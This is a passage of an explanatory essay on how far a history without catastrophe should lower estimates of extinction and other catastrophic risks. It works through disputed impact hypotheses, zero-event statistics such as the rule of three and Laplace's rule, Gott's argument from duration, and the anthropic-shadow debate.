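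Sweatman, Powell and colleagues replied for the defenders in *Rebuttal of Holliday et al.'s comprehensive Gish gallop*. (A Gish gallop is a flood of weak arguments meant to overwhelm an opponent.) They pointed to microscopic diamonds, tiny spheres and extra platinum at more than 50 sites on five continents. Sweatman (2024) added in a blog post, *Rejection of Holliday et al.'s comprehensive Gish gallop*, that most of the disagreements were about interpretation, for example of radiocarbon dates, and that this is normal in science.

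Sweatman has a point about the word "refutation", since poor evidence for an impact does not show that there was no impact. But the 50 sites are weaker support than they sound. If every impact left tiny spheres, and half of all ordinary layers also contained them, finding spheres would only double the odds of an impact. Extra sites would add little if one ordinary cause, such as volcanic fallout, could have affected them all. If researchers test only the layer of the expected age, they can't tell how often ordinary layers contain the same materials. Alvarez and colleagues had avoided this problem by testing other clays at Gubbio for iridium.

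*PLOS One* raised this objection when it retracted two papers by supporters of the hypothesis in February 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions*. One paper described shocked quartz at three American sites. The journal found problems with the dates and noted that the researchers had not analysed the sediment above and below the supposed impact layer. The other paper reported comet dust from the sea floor near Greenland, but some of it was common plankton. Christopher Moore, the corresponding author of both papers, stands by the data and calls the core issue "procedural".

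A study published in April 2026 tested for both an impact and eruptions. *In 2019, divers cut two mud columns from a Florida sinkhole* (Dolan, 2026) describes how a team led by Lucien Nana Yobo measured osmium, a rare metal, in mud from before, during and after the start of the cooling. The ratio of two osmium isotopes was usually 0.72, but it fell to 0.51 in the layer where the cooling begins and to 0.39 in a layer nine centimetres deeper. Either meteorites or magma from deep in the Earth could explain the drop, so the team also measured five related metals. Meteorites contain all six metals in fairly even proportions, while volcanic gas is rich in only some of them, and the mud matched volcanic gas. Two separate drops also fit a series of eruptions better than a single impact.

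Platinum in Greenland's ice had been one of the best arguments for the comet. But *A possible volcanic origin for the Greenland ice core Pt anomaly* notes that the spike lasted 14 years, which suits a long eruption better than an instantaneous event. *Platinum Group Elements Do Not Support a Meteorite Impact* (2026), a conference talk, reports that related metals did not rise with the platinum. The talk dates the spike to slightly after the cooling began, while other critics date it to about 50 years before. Dating is a problem throughout this dispute. Even the Florida layer, which is among the best dated, is 12,820 years old give or take 50, and two layers with dates that precise can seem to match and still be a century apart.

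Kennett, Mayewski and colleagues (2026), in *The cause of the Younger Dryas (YD) cooling event*, again present platinum-group metals, shocked quartz and microscopic diamonds as possible signs of an impact. The volcanic explanation is also incomplete. According to Whalen, a journalist at The Debrief, Nana Yobo's team claims only that eruptions triggered the cooling, and does not explain why it lasted so long. The cause of the Younger Dryas is still unsettled, but the case for a comet is weaker than it was a few years ago.

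### Tall el-Hammam

Bunch, LeCompte and colleagues (2021) claimed that an object from space exploded over Tall el-Hammam, a Bronze Age city near the Dead Sea, in about 1650 BCE. They thought the explosion was larger than the one that flattened forest at Tunguska, Siberia, in 1908, and that memories of it might have inspired the biblical story of Sodom.

Ruins are poor evidence of an airburst, because wars, fires and earthquakes also destroy cities. The claim therefore depended on minerals that seemed to need extraordinary heat to form and on damage that seemed to match Tunguska. Two geologists, Jaret and Harris, found errors in the analysis of the minerals. According to the retraction note that AlterNet (2021) later added to its news story, the physicists Boslough and Bruno found that the comparison relied on sources that exaggerated the temperature, wind and blast at Tunguska. Boslough also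 alleged in *Sodom Meteor Strike Claims Should Be Taken with a Pillar of Salt* that key images had been altered to fit the biblical story.

*Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April 2025. Its editors were "no longer confident" in the conclusions, The Jerusalem Post reports. George Howard, a co-author, called the decision "frankly disgusting", according to Retraction Watch's *Sodom comet paper to be retracted two years after editor’s note* (2025). The biblical connection may have made the claim too attractive, as the Genesis flood had done for Sedgwick's claim about gravels.

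The Comet Research Group was behind both this paper and the two that *PLOS One* retracted. The retractions are therefore not independent failures, and they are better evidence about one group's methods than about how often claims of catastrophe are wrong.

### The same standard of proof

Lyell might have rejected all three claims on principle, but their modern critics did not. Bailer-Jones called the proposed links between comet showers and the Sun's surroundings "a priori reasonable suggestions". Boslough, an expert on airbursts, has no doubt that they happen. After 1980 geologists were willing to consider such ideas, and rejected these because the evidence was poor.

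Impacts happen, but an impact at any particular time is unlikely. Objects wider than 140 metres hit Earth once every 25,000 years on average, so the prior probability that one hit in the same century as the start of the Younger Dryas is about 0.4%. Raising that to even odds would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250. A swarm of comet fragments large enough to affect a whole hemisphere is presumably rarer and would need stronger evidence.

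The successes of Bretz and Alvarez justified raising the prior for catastrophes from almost nothing to whatever the known rates and causes support, but not accepting weaker evidence. Someone who forecasts an AI catastrophe can fairly ask critics not to dismiss the idea just because it is catastrophic, but comparing those critics to Flint is not evidence for the forecast.

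## How much should a record without catastrophe lower the estimated risk?

How much a record without catastrophe should lower an estimate of risk depends on how long the record is, what one believed beforehand, and how large an event must be to count as a catastrophe. The size threshold matters because a few centuries that contain many catastrophes by a low threshold can contain none by a higher one.

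### Calm at what threshold?

In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population at the time. Eleven events since 1500 have killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of such an event each year. They are the two world wars, the influenza pandemic of 1918, two epidemics in sixteenth-century Mexico and six famines, most of them in India.

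Steinhardt's rate for events that kill at least 10% of humanity is 0.2% a year. No event since 1500 was that deadly, so this figure comes from a curve, not a count. Above the 1% threshold, events become rarer roughly in proportion to the share of people they kill, so one that is ten times as deadly is about a tenth as frequent. The list has only two events above 10%, the Plague of Justinian, which killed about 15% of humanity in the 540s, and the Black Death, which killed about 27%. Two events in the list's 2,250 years is about 0.09% a year, about half the rate from the curve. There is little reason to expect a closer match, because the events are so few and because What We Owe the Future's *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe* (2023) traces the death tolls to scattered sources of varying reliability.

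These rates matter for AI because an AI catastrophe need not kill everyone. Without accounting for AI, Steinhardt's curve gives a 5% chance that something will kill a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. In the published version, *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt expects AI to add another 10 percentage points, based on personal judgement rather than the list.

The list contains no event above 1% since the Second World War. If the chance of such an event were 2% a year, there would be about a 20% chance of 81 quiet years in a row, so the calm is only weak evidence that the world has become safer. The evidence looks stronger if we compare this period with 1900 to 1945, which had four of these events. At that rate, the chance of 81 quiet years would be less than one in a thousand. But Steinhardt suspects that the apparent excess of catastrophes between 1850 and 1950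 results from better reporting. The hazard can certainly vary, though. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* puts the chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 at between 0.3% and 1.9% a year, depending on the period.

Humans have not gone extinct, which is evidence that extinction is rare. If Steinhardt's curve continued to events that kill everyone, they would happen about once in 5,000 years. We would expect 40 of them in 200,000 years, and the chance of none would be exp(−40), which is less than one in a hundred quadrillion. So extinction must be far rarer than extrapolating from smaller disasters suggests, unless survivors would see a past without extinction however high the risk was. The argument from stability is strongest here because the record is much longer than the return period it rules out.

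### No events in T years

The rule of three turns a record like this into an upper limit. At a constant hazard rate r, the chance of no event in T years, exp(−rT), is 5% when rT is almost exactly 3, so

upper limit on r at 95% confidence = 3/T.

If a type of event happens at a constant rate and has not occurred in n years, we can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 3/n per year, because any higher rate would produce a record with no events less than 5% of the time. The same rule works for separate trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For example, after 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can be fairly confident that the death rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

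Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate instead of a limit. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn that contains an unknown share of black ones, and putting each ball back. He treated every possible share, from none to all, as equally likely. Averaged over all these shares, the chance of drawing n white balls in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that a run of n white balls continues, (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that the next ball is black is therefore

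1/(n + 2).

The philosopher of science John Norton describes how Laplace used this to calculate the odds of another sunrise. Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or about 1.8 million days, which put the odds in favour at about 1.8 million to one.

We can apply both rules to humanity's survival, using a cautious 200,000 years for the age of the species, and to the time since anyone last used nuclear weapons in war, at Nagasaki. That second record reached 81 years in August 2026 (ABC News, *Nagasaki marks 81 years since atomic bomb*, 2026).

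| Record | Years | Rule of three: highest yearly rate | Laplace: chance next year | Laplace: chance in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human extinction | 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05% |
| No use of nuclear weapons in war | 81 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 83 | 55% |

Unlike the human record, the nuclear record is not reassuring. Eighty-one years without nuclear use are compatible with a hazard of 3.7% a year, which would mean an average wait of 27 years for the next use. The count also makes the risk look lower than it should, because starting the clock just after the last use guarantees a count of zero. If we start it in July 1945, with the first test, and treat the two bombings as one event, Laplace's estimate for next year doubles to 2.4%. However, a single use could fall far short of a global catastrophe, so the hazard of a catastrophic nuclear war must be lower than the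 hazard of any use.

Before the first year of a record, Laplace's rule gives the event a 50% chance of happening in that year. It therefore implies that the first humans had only a 1 in 200,001 chance of humanity lasting the 200,000 years it has. If we count in days, that becomes about 1 in 73 million, although the choice of unit should make no difference. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction that makes the result independent of the unit. After T years without an event, the corrected chance of one in the next m years is m/(T + m). For long records, this hardly changes the forecast.

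### Two hundred thousand years of human survival

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of humanity to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together. This method covers even hazards that nobody has discovered, because our ancestors had to survive those as well. Adding up the probabilities of known hazards, such as asteroids and volcanoes, could miss them.

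They assumed a constant extinction rate, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well, and compared the chance of surviving 200,000 years at different rates with the chance at a very low rate, one extinction per 100 million years. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is a tenth of the chance at the very low rate. At 1 in 14,000 a year, it is a millionth. They therefore considered the natural rate likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost certain to be below 1 in 14,000. If the rate has varied, the same limits apply to its average.

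The starting date matters, and the team tried four:

| Start of the record | Years | Yearly rate that makes survival a tenth as likely | Yearly rate that makes survival a millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, from Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
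| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The limit of 1 in 870,000 in the last row may be too low for a single species, because it is based on the two million years that the genus *Homo* has survived. *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* both died out during that time.

The team checked the limits against evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival. Estimates of mammal extinction rates go up to 1.8 per million years for each species, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median lifespan of human species and their close extinct relatives is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. The 18 known mass extinctions of the last 541 million years came about once every 30 million years. These figures are all well within the limits and suggest that the true annual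 rate is nearer to one in a million, well below even the limit of 1 in 87,000.

Large volcanic eruptions seem to conflict with these limits on the rate of human extinction. By one estimate, an eruption that throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happens once every 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues wrote that this exceeds even their loosest limit, but that limit is once in 14,000 years, which is slightly more frequent. The eruption rate does far exceed their limit of once in 87,000 years. The limits can still be right if most of these eruptions could not have killed everyone.

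The worst eruption of the last two million years, at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, is a useful test. Steinhardt mentions a 97% fall in the human population at that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call the evidence for a collapse controversial. They note that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and that most great apes show no sign of a crash. Their case is stronger, though a short disaster followed by a quick recovery could have escaped notice. They also modelled whether the need for surviving observers could have distorted their limits, and concluded that a large distortion was unlikely.

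The limits apply only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so they don't cover nuclear weapons, human-caused climate change, or AI. To show how much this matters, the team used President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the loosest limit on natural risk. Both numbers are guesses, but the limits on natural risk give no reason to lower either.

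The record can still help when a modern change makes an old danger worse. Suppose someone claims that natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year. For this to fit the limits, modern travel and crowding must have multiplied the danger by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the tightest limit. Anyone making this claim can then try to show that such an increase is realistic.

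### Gott's argument from duration

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how much longer something will last from its age alone. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, recounts that Gott thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. If there was nothing special about the time of his visit, there was a 50% chance that the visit came during the middle half of the wall's life. In that case, the wall would last for another third of its age to three times its age, or 2.66 to 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

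The usual version of the argument has 95% confidence, and Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, sets it out.

1. Something has lasted T years, and we are observing it at a random moment in its life.
2. There is a 95% chance that this moment is in neither the first fortieth nor the last fortieth of its life.
3. If we are at the end of the first fortieth, thirty-nine fortieths remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past.
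4. If we are at the beginning of the last fortieth, the future is 1/39 as long as the past.
5. So with 95% confidence, it will last between T/39 and 39T more years.

For a human species 200,000 years old, this gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. After 81 years without nuclear war, it gives between two and 3,200 more. The upper end of each range is about 1,500 times the lower end, so the method rules out very little.

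Gott tested the method on the 44 plays and musicals running in and around Broadway on the day the original paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their predicted intervals. The method also worked for about 94% of the 313 world leaders then in power. These tests confirm that the intervals are right about as often as they should be across a whole group, but they do not show that the method predicts well for a particular member once we know its age.

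The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, illustrated this objection with a bet on dogs. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six older than ten. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

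Gott replied that his rule applies to a dog chosen at random, and that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. He also would not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, since the guests have come specifically to see it begin. These exceptions are reasonable, but in making them Gott concedes much of Caves's point. Once we know how old a dog is and how long dogs live, we should use that knowledge. Caves shows that after learning the dog's age, we should discard the lifespans shorter than that age and keep our prior for the rest. Gott's rule then follows only from a prior with no typical lifespan.

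Gott accepts that other data can give a narrower answer. When President Clinton had been in office for 127 days, the rule gave a range of three to 4,953 more days. The record of earlier presidents and the constitutional limit on terms narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796, and Clinton left after 2,795 more days. Gott defends using age alone for humanity because we have no data on how long other intelligent species last, but we do know how long mammal species last. Gott's own calculation from mammals gives our species between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. The lower end is about ten times the 5,100 years given by the original rule. The fossil record therefore supports the argument from stability better than Gott's rule does.

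Knowing how an event comes about can also make a long wait much less informative. By 2008 the Chicago Cubs had gone 99 years without winning baseball's World Series, which they next won in 2016. Caves notes that in 2008 Gott's rule gave them a 50% chance of waiting at least another 99 years, but that the chance would be 3.5% if each of the 30 teams were equally likely to win each year.

### The Lindy effect

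The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer in the future. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after Lindy's, a delicatessen in a story about predicting the length of comedians' careers. The writer Nassim Taleb popularized it with the example that if a book has been in print for 40 years, we can expect it to stay in print for another 40.

People use the term "Lindy effect" for several claims. The weakest is that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. In one stronger version, the average remaining lifespan equals the present age, and in another, the median does. Ord shows that the two strong versions can't both be true, because they require different distributions of lifespans. Under the median version, something has a one in three chance of reaching three times its present age, and the average remaining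 lifespan is infinite because a few things last for an enormously long time.

Taleb explains the effect by saying that some things become more robust as they survive shocks. Ord shows that it can arise without any such change. A radioactive atom of an unknown kind, for example, has a constant hazard rate, so it does not become more robust with age. But the longer it survives, the more evidence we have that it is one of the more stable kinds, and the longer we should expect it to keep surviving.

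Suppose that we know only that the hazard rate lies between zero and some maximum K, with every value equally likely. Averaging the survival chance exp(−kt) over all those values of k gives

(1 − exp(−Kt)) / (Kt),

which is close to 1/(Kt) once t is large. From then on, the chance of survival halves whenever the age doubles, and the estimated hazard rate is close to 1/t. With a maximum of 1% a year, the estimate starts at 0.5%. After 100 quiet years it has fallen only to 0.42%, but after 1,000 years it is 0.1% and after 10,000 years 0.01%. A record becomes powerful evidence only when it is much longer than the waiting times that seemed plausible beforehand.

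The effect can persist even if the hazard is rising. If the hazard rises in proportion to age but we do not know how steeply, the median remaining life is about 41% of the present age instead of 100%. If the hazard grows exponentially, as it does for ageing people, the effect disappears. It also fades if the hazard has a known minimum, because more quiet years cannot push the estimate below it.

Natural extinction fits these conditions well, since the risks from known natural hazards are tiny and have not been rising exponentially. The long record is more useful for estimating the risk from a new technology if Taleb's explanation is right, because robustness gained from past shocks may carry over to new ones.

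### How the prior drives the answer

When no event has happened, the choice of prior can matter more than the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new dye that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients. Doctors have tried the new one on 167 patients, and none has reacted.

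The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old dye, even though the new one has harmed nobody. Laplace's rule gives the next patient a 0.59% chance of a reaction, but its prior implies an even chance that a new dye harms more than half of its patients, which few doctors would assume. Winkler and colleagues instead start from the risk of the old dye and give this prior about as much weight as data from 28 patients. The next patient's chance of a reaction is then 0.022%, about 27 times lower than Laplace's figure from the same data.

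Treating an upper limit as an estimate can make a danger look smaller as well as larger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while a proper estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. Similarly, someone who mistakes 1 in 14,000 for the natural risk of extinction will think that an equal risk from AI would double the danger. If the natural risk is nearer one in a million, that same AI risk would multiply the danger by about 70. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the exaggeration compounds when people combine several such limits.

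A simple formula shows how far a quiet record should move an estimate. In the family of priors that Winkler and colleagues use, a prior is equivalent to some amount of imaginary experience. If it is worth N years, then after T years without an event

new estimate = old estimate × N / (N + T).

The table applies this to a record of 81 quiet years.

| Prior, as imaginary experience | Yearly chance before the record | Yearly chance after 81 quiet years |
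|---|---|---|
| 1 event in 2 years (Laplace) | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1 event in 100 years | 1% | 0.55% |
| 10 events in 1,000 years | 1% | 0.93% |
| 1 event in 10,000 years | 0.01% | 0.0099% |

Two of these people start at 1% and see the same 81-year record. The one whose figure was a rough guess should nearly halve it, while the one with much firmer evidence should hardly change it. So we can't argue that a record should greatly lower someone's estimate without knowing what the estimate is based on.

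None of these priors allows for the possibility that the event can never happen. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) discusses alternatives to Laplace's rule that give predictions closer to common sense. Suppose someone assigns a 50% chance that restraint has permanently ended the use of nuclear weapons, and otherwise uses Laplace's prior, which treats every yearly probability of use as equally likely. After 81 years without use, the chance of permanent restraint rises to 82 in 83, and the chance of use next year is about 1 in 6,900, compared with 1 in 83 under Laplace's prior alone. Almost all of the extra reassurance comes from the initial assumption of a 50% chance of permanent restraint.

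The prior matters much less when the record is 200,000 years long. Even if we give an initial estimate of natural extinction risk as much weight as 10,000 years of experience, that record should lower it to about a twenty-first of its original value. Four years of widely used AI without catastrophe should lower an estimate given the weight of 100 years of experience by only about 4%.

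## Are we bound to find ourselves with a safe past?

Nobody can find in their own past an event that would have prevented them from existing. If an asteroid 20 kilometres wide had hit the Earth within the last million years, we would not be here to look for its crater, so we were certain not to find one, however often such asteroids hit. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises when some outcomes would have left nobody to observe them. It could undermine the best argument from stability so far, which is based on 200,000 years of human survival.

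In *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes*, the astrophysicist Ćirković (2008) uses the asteroid example to criticise geologists. He argues that the uniformitarianism of Hutton and Lyell lulled many scientists into "a false sense of security", because they used the past as a guide to the future and that past could not have contained the worst events. This overstates how widely Lyell's strict doctrine was accepted. But the statistical point doesn't depend on the history, since even a convinced catastrophist who counted the same craters would have the same problem.

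### A thousand planets

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) measures the effect with a simple model of 1,000 planets like the Earth. During some period, each planet has a probability P of an enormous volcanic eruption. If one happens, the planet still has observers later with probability Q.

Suppose there are 1,000 planets, the chance of an eruption on each (P) is 0.5, and the chance that observers survive one (Q) is 0.1. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, and all of them have observers. Of the 500 that have an eruption, only 50 still have observers afterwards. So only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past.

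Bayes' rule gives the same result for any P and Q. The chance that the catastrophe is in our past, given that we exist, is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The numerator is the chance that the catastrophe happened and observers survived it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the catastrophe never happened. With Ćirković's numbers, the fraction is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. The true probability, 0.5, is 5.5 times as high.

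The size of the gap depends mostly on how deadly the event is. These are the figures for P = 0.5:

| Chance that observers survive (Q) | Share of observers with the event in their past | True probability divided by that share |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.7% | 1.005 |
| 90% | 47% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 50.5 |
| 0% | 0% | infinite |

The top row shows why the effect hardly matters for smaller events. Observers nearly always survive an ordinary eruption or a small impact, so geologists can count these events without correcting for planets where no observers survived.

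Selection can also make the past look too violent. A smaller asteroid than the one at Chicxulub might have left the dinosaurs in place, and a much larger one might have killed our ancestors too. If intelligent life tends to need a mass extinction or two before it can evolve, observers will find mass extinctions in their past even if such events are rare. Ćirković mentions this possibility and says it is extremely hard to quantify.

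### The shadow and what lies outside it

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) gave the effect its usual name. "Anthropic" means relating to the existence of observers, and the shadow is the set of past events that nobody could have lived to discover. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

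In their account, the shadow lowers estimates for hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that are still quite uncertain, and whose frequency scientists judge mainly from traces on Earth. Giant volcanic eruptions fit these conditions best, because there is little evidence about them from beyond Earth.

"Anthropic Shadow" also plots the known craters on Earth by size and age. Hardly any are both large and young, which the paper presents as a possible illustration of the shadow. The illustration is weak because, if a 10-kilometre asteroid arrives every 100 million years on average, there is about a 52% chance of none in the 66 million years since the Chicxulub impact, even without a selection effect.

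The Moon offers a way around the problem. An asteroid that hits the Moon kills nobody on Earth, however large it is, so the Moon's craters can include sizes that no observer could find in the Earth's recent past. They also erode far more slowly than craters on Earth. Ćirković and colleagues explain that in 2010 this record was more useful in principle than in practice, because scientists could not date many lunar craters precisely and most of the largest came from a bombardment about four billion years ago. Telescopes help more, because astronomers can estimate the impact rate from asteroids now in orbit, and that estimate doesn't depend on the Earth having survived past impacts. Counts of exploding stars in other galaxies avoid the problem in the same way.

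Some imaginable disasters leave no evidence of this kind. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. We could not see it happen to another star, because the light would reach us at the same time as the collapse. In 1983 the physicists Hut and Rees argued that particle accelerators would not set it off, since the Earth and Moon have survived 4.5 billion years of natural collisions at much higher energies. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this argument should not reassure us, because nobody could have observed any other outcome.

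### Why the Earth's late formation matters

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, used the date when the Earth formed, rather than the Earth's survival, to put an upper limit on the rate of such events.

1. Habitable planets formed at many different times after the Big Bang, and astronomers have models of how many formed when.
2. If events that sterilise whole regions of space were frequent, few regions would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early.
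3. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late.
4. So these events are probably not frequent.

If such catastrophes struck any given region once every billion years on average, a region would be about 60 times as likely to be intact 5 billion years after the Big Bang as after 9.1 billion, when Earth formed. An observer should then be surprised to live on a planet that formed as late as ours. Nobody knows how long intelligent life takes to evolve, but that time cancels out of the calculation.

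The average interval between sterilising events is longer than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and longer than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. Tegmark and Bostrom summarise this as a limit of about one event per billion years, or a chance of one in ten million per century.

The limit covers only catastrophes that would permanently sterilise a planet and whose rate does not depend on human activity. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war and engineered germs, and the same reasoning excludes AI, which became possible only once people had the technology. They can extend the limit to accelerators because the same kind of collisions occur naturally. If natural collisions would trigger the disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, the yearly risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion.

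### Survival as evidence

In the planet model, we start with a known P and calculate what observers will usually find. We need to do the reverse and estimate P from the record we have. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow disappears when we reason from the record to P.

To see why, suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets and 1,000 safe ones. The probability of an eruption is 0.5 on each dangerous planet and 0.1 on each safe one, and Q is 0.1 on both kinds.

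| | Dangerous planets | Safe planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, and observers survive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, and nobody survives | 450 | 90 |
| Total with observers | 550 | 910 |

If we live on one of these planets and find no eruption in our past, we are on one of 900 safe planets or 500 dangerous ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1.8 in favour of a safe planet. Ignoring selection effects gives the same ratio, 0.9 divided by 0.5. If we do find an eruption, the ratio is 50 to 10, or 5, in favour of a dangerous planet, and ignoring selection effects again gives the same answer, 0.5 divided by 0.1.

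The ratio of 1.8 is the product of two others. Observers are more common on safe planets (910 against 550), a ratio of 1.65. Among planets with observers, a quiet past is only slightly more common on the safe ones (98.9% against 90.9%), a ratio of 1.09. The shadow argument uses only the 1.09. Over ten such periods without an eruption, the full ratio grows to 357, while the shadow argument's ratio grows only to 2.3.

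Thomas compares this omission to interpreting a medical test without asking how common the disease is. He concludes that the observed frequency of eruptions is a good estimate of the true rate if the record is long enough.

He supports this with a story about two people. Jack lives on Earth and would not exist if there had been a fatal eruption. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no such danger, and studies the Earth's history. Jill can obviously count the Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything Jill knows about the eruptions, and each knows that the other exists. The only thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is "I am Jack", and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

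Toby Crisford had made much the same case in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, with an example about Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. A player who keeps the same gun for a second round has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a player who switches has about a 0.1% chance. Anyone who would rather keep the gun is treating survival as evidence that it is the safer one, even though they could not have observed any other outcome.

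The statistician Jonas Moss objected in a comment that we never see the worlds in which observers died, so we should calculate everything on the assumption that they lived. Moss later added a note withdrawing the argument.

### Does the answer depend on a theory of observers?

Philosophers have two well-known rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. Under the self-indication assumption, you also give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. The rules often disagree. *How to Select Observers* (Garisto, 2020) shows how much can depend on the way an observer is selected. A prison has one block with two cells and another with six. A prisoner who knows only that their cell is numbered 2 is equally likely to be in either block, because each has one such cell. But if a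 warden picks a block at random, then a cell within it, and the cell turns out to be number 2, the chance that it is in the small block is 75%.

Jessica Taylor's *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023) applies both rules to the Cold War. In her example, the Cold War has a 99% chance of causing extinction in a high-risk world and a 10% chance in a low-risk one. A billion people live before it, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Before considering when they live, someone using self-sampling gives high risk a probability of 50%. Someone using self-indication gives it 43.6%, because high-risk worlds tend to have fewer people. Once they learn that they live after the Cold War, both put the odds at 90 to 1 in favour of low risk. The rules agree because every world that is still possible has the same total population.

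Taylor had expected self-sampling to support the shadow but changed her mind after doing the calculation. Her result is a serious problem for the shadow because its defenders can't simply appeal to self-sampling, the better-known rule, which had seemed to support their view.

### The premise that decides it

The shadow does appear under a narrower assumption. Suppose that all 1,000 planets are of the same kind, but we don't know which. About 550 planets will have observers if they are all dangerous and 910 if they are all safe, so there will be observers either way. If we think of ourselves as a random draw from the observers who have reached our stage of history, our being here is certain on both hypotheses and has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only the ratio of 1.09 is left, which is why the shadow appears.

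The answer therefore depends on whether our survival so far is evidence about the hazard or something we must assume before we look at the evidence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), a paper on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, identifies the same choice in the debate about why life exists.

Thomas illustrates the choice with an example. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack is almost no evidence about the diet. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people at random and they had all lived to 100, that would be excellent evidence. Defenders of the shadow have to say that humanity is like the first group, so that we were always going to be looking at a survivor.

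There are good reasons to doubt this. Crisford points out that nobody has explained what counts as the same stage of history on different planets. It could mean 4.5 billion years after a planet forms, or 100,000 years after its inhabitants start to talk. If we widen the group to include observers who lived earlier, survival becomes evidence again, though a different argument for pessimism may then apply: we are unlikely to be among the very first humans, so the species will probably end fairly soon. Lukas Finnveden thinks a group defined by stage of development probably does produce a shadow, but he calls such a group "kind of a wild reference class".

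Thomas bases his own case on a rule about chance. If you know who you are and know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should be 50% confident of heads. If the toss affects how many people will ever live, this can conflict with applying the same rule before you know which person you are. Thomas keeps the rule for people who know who they are, because otherwise nobody could reason about an ordinary coin without first working out its effect on the future population. This seems right, though it is the step that a determined defender of the shadow would reject.

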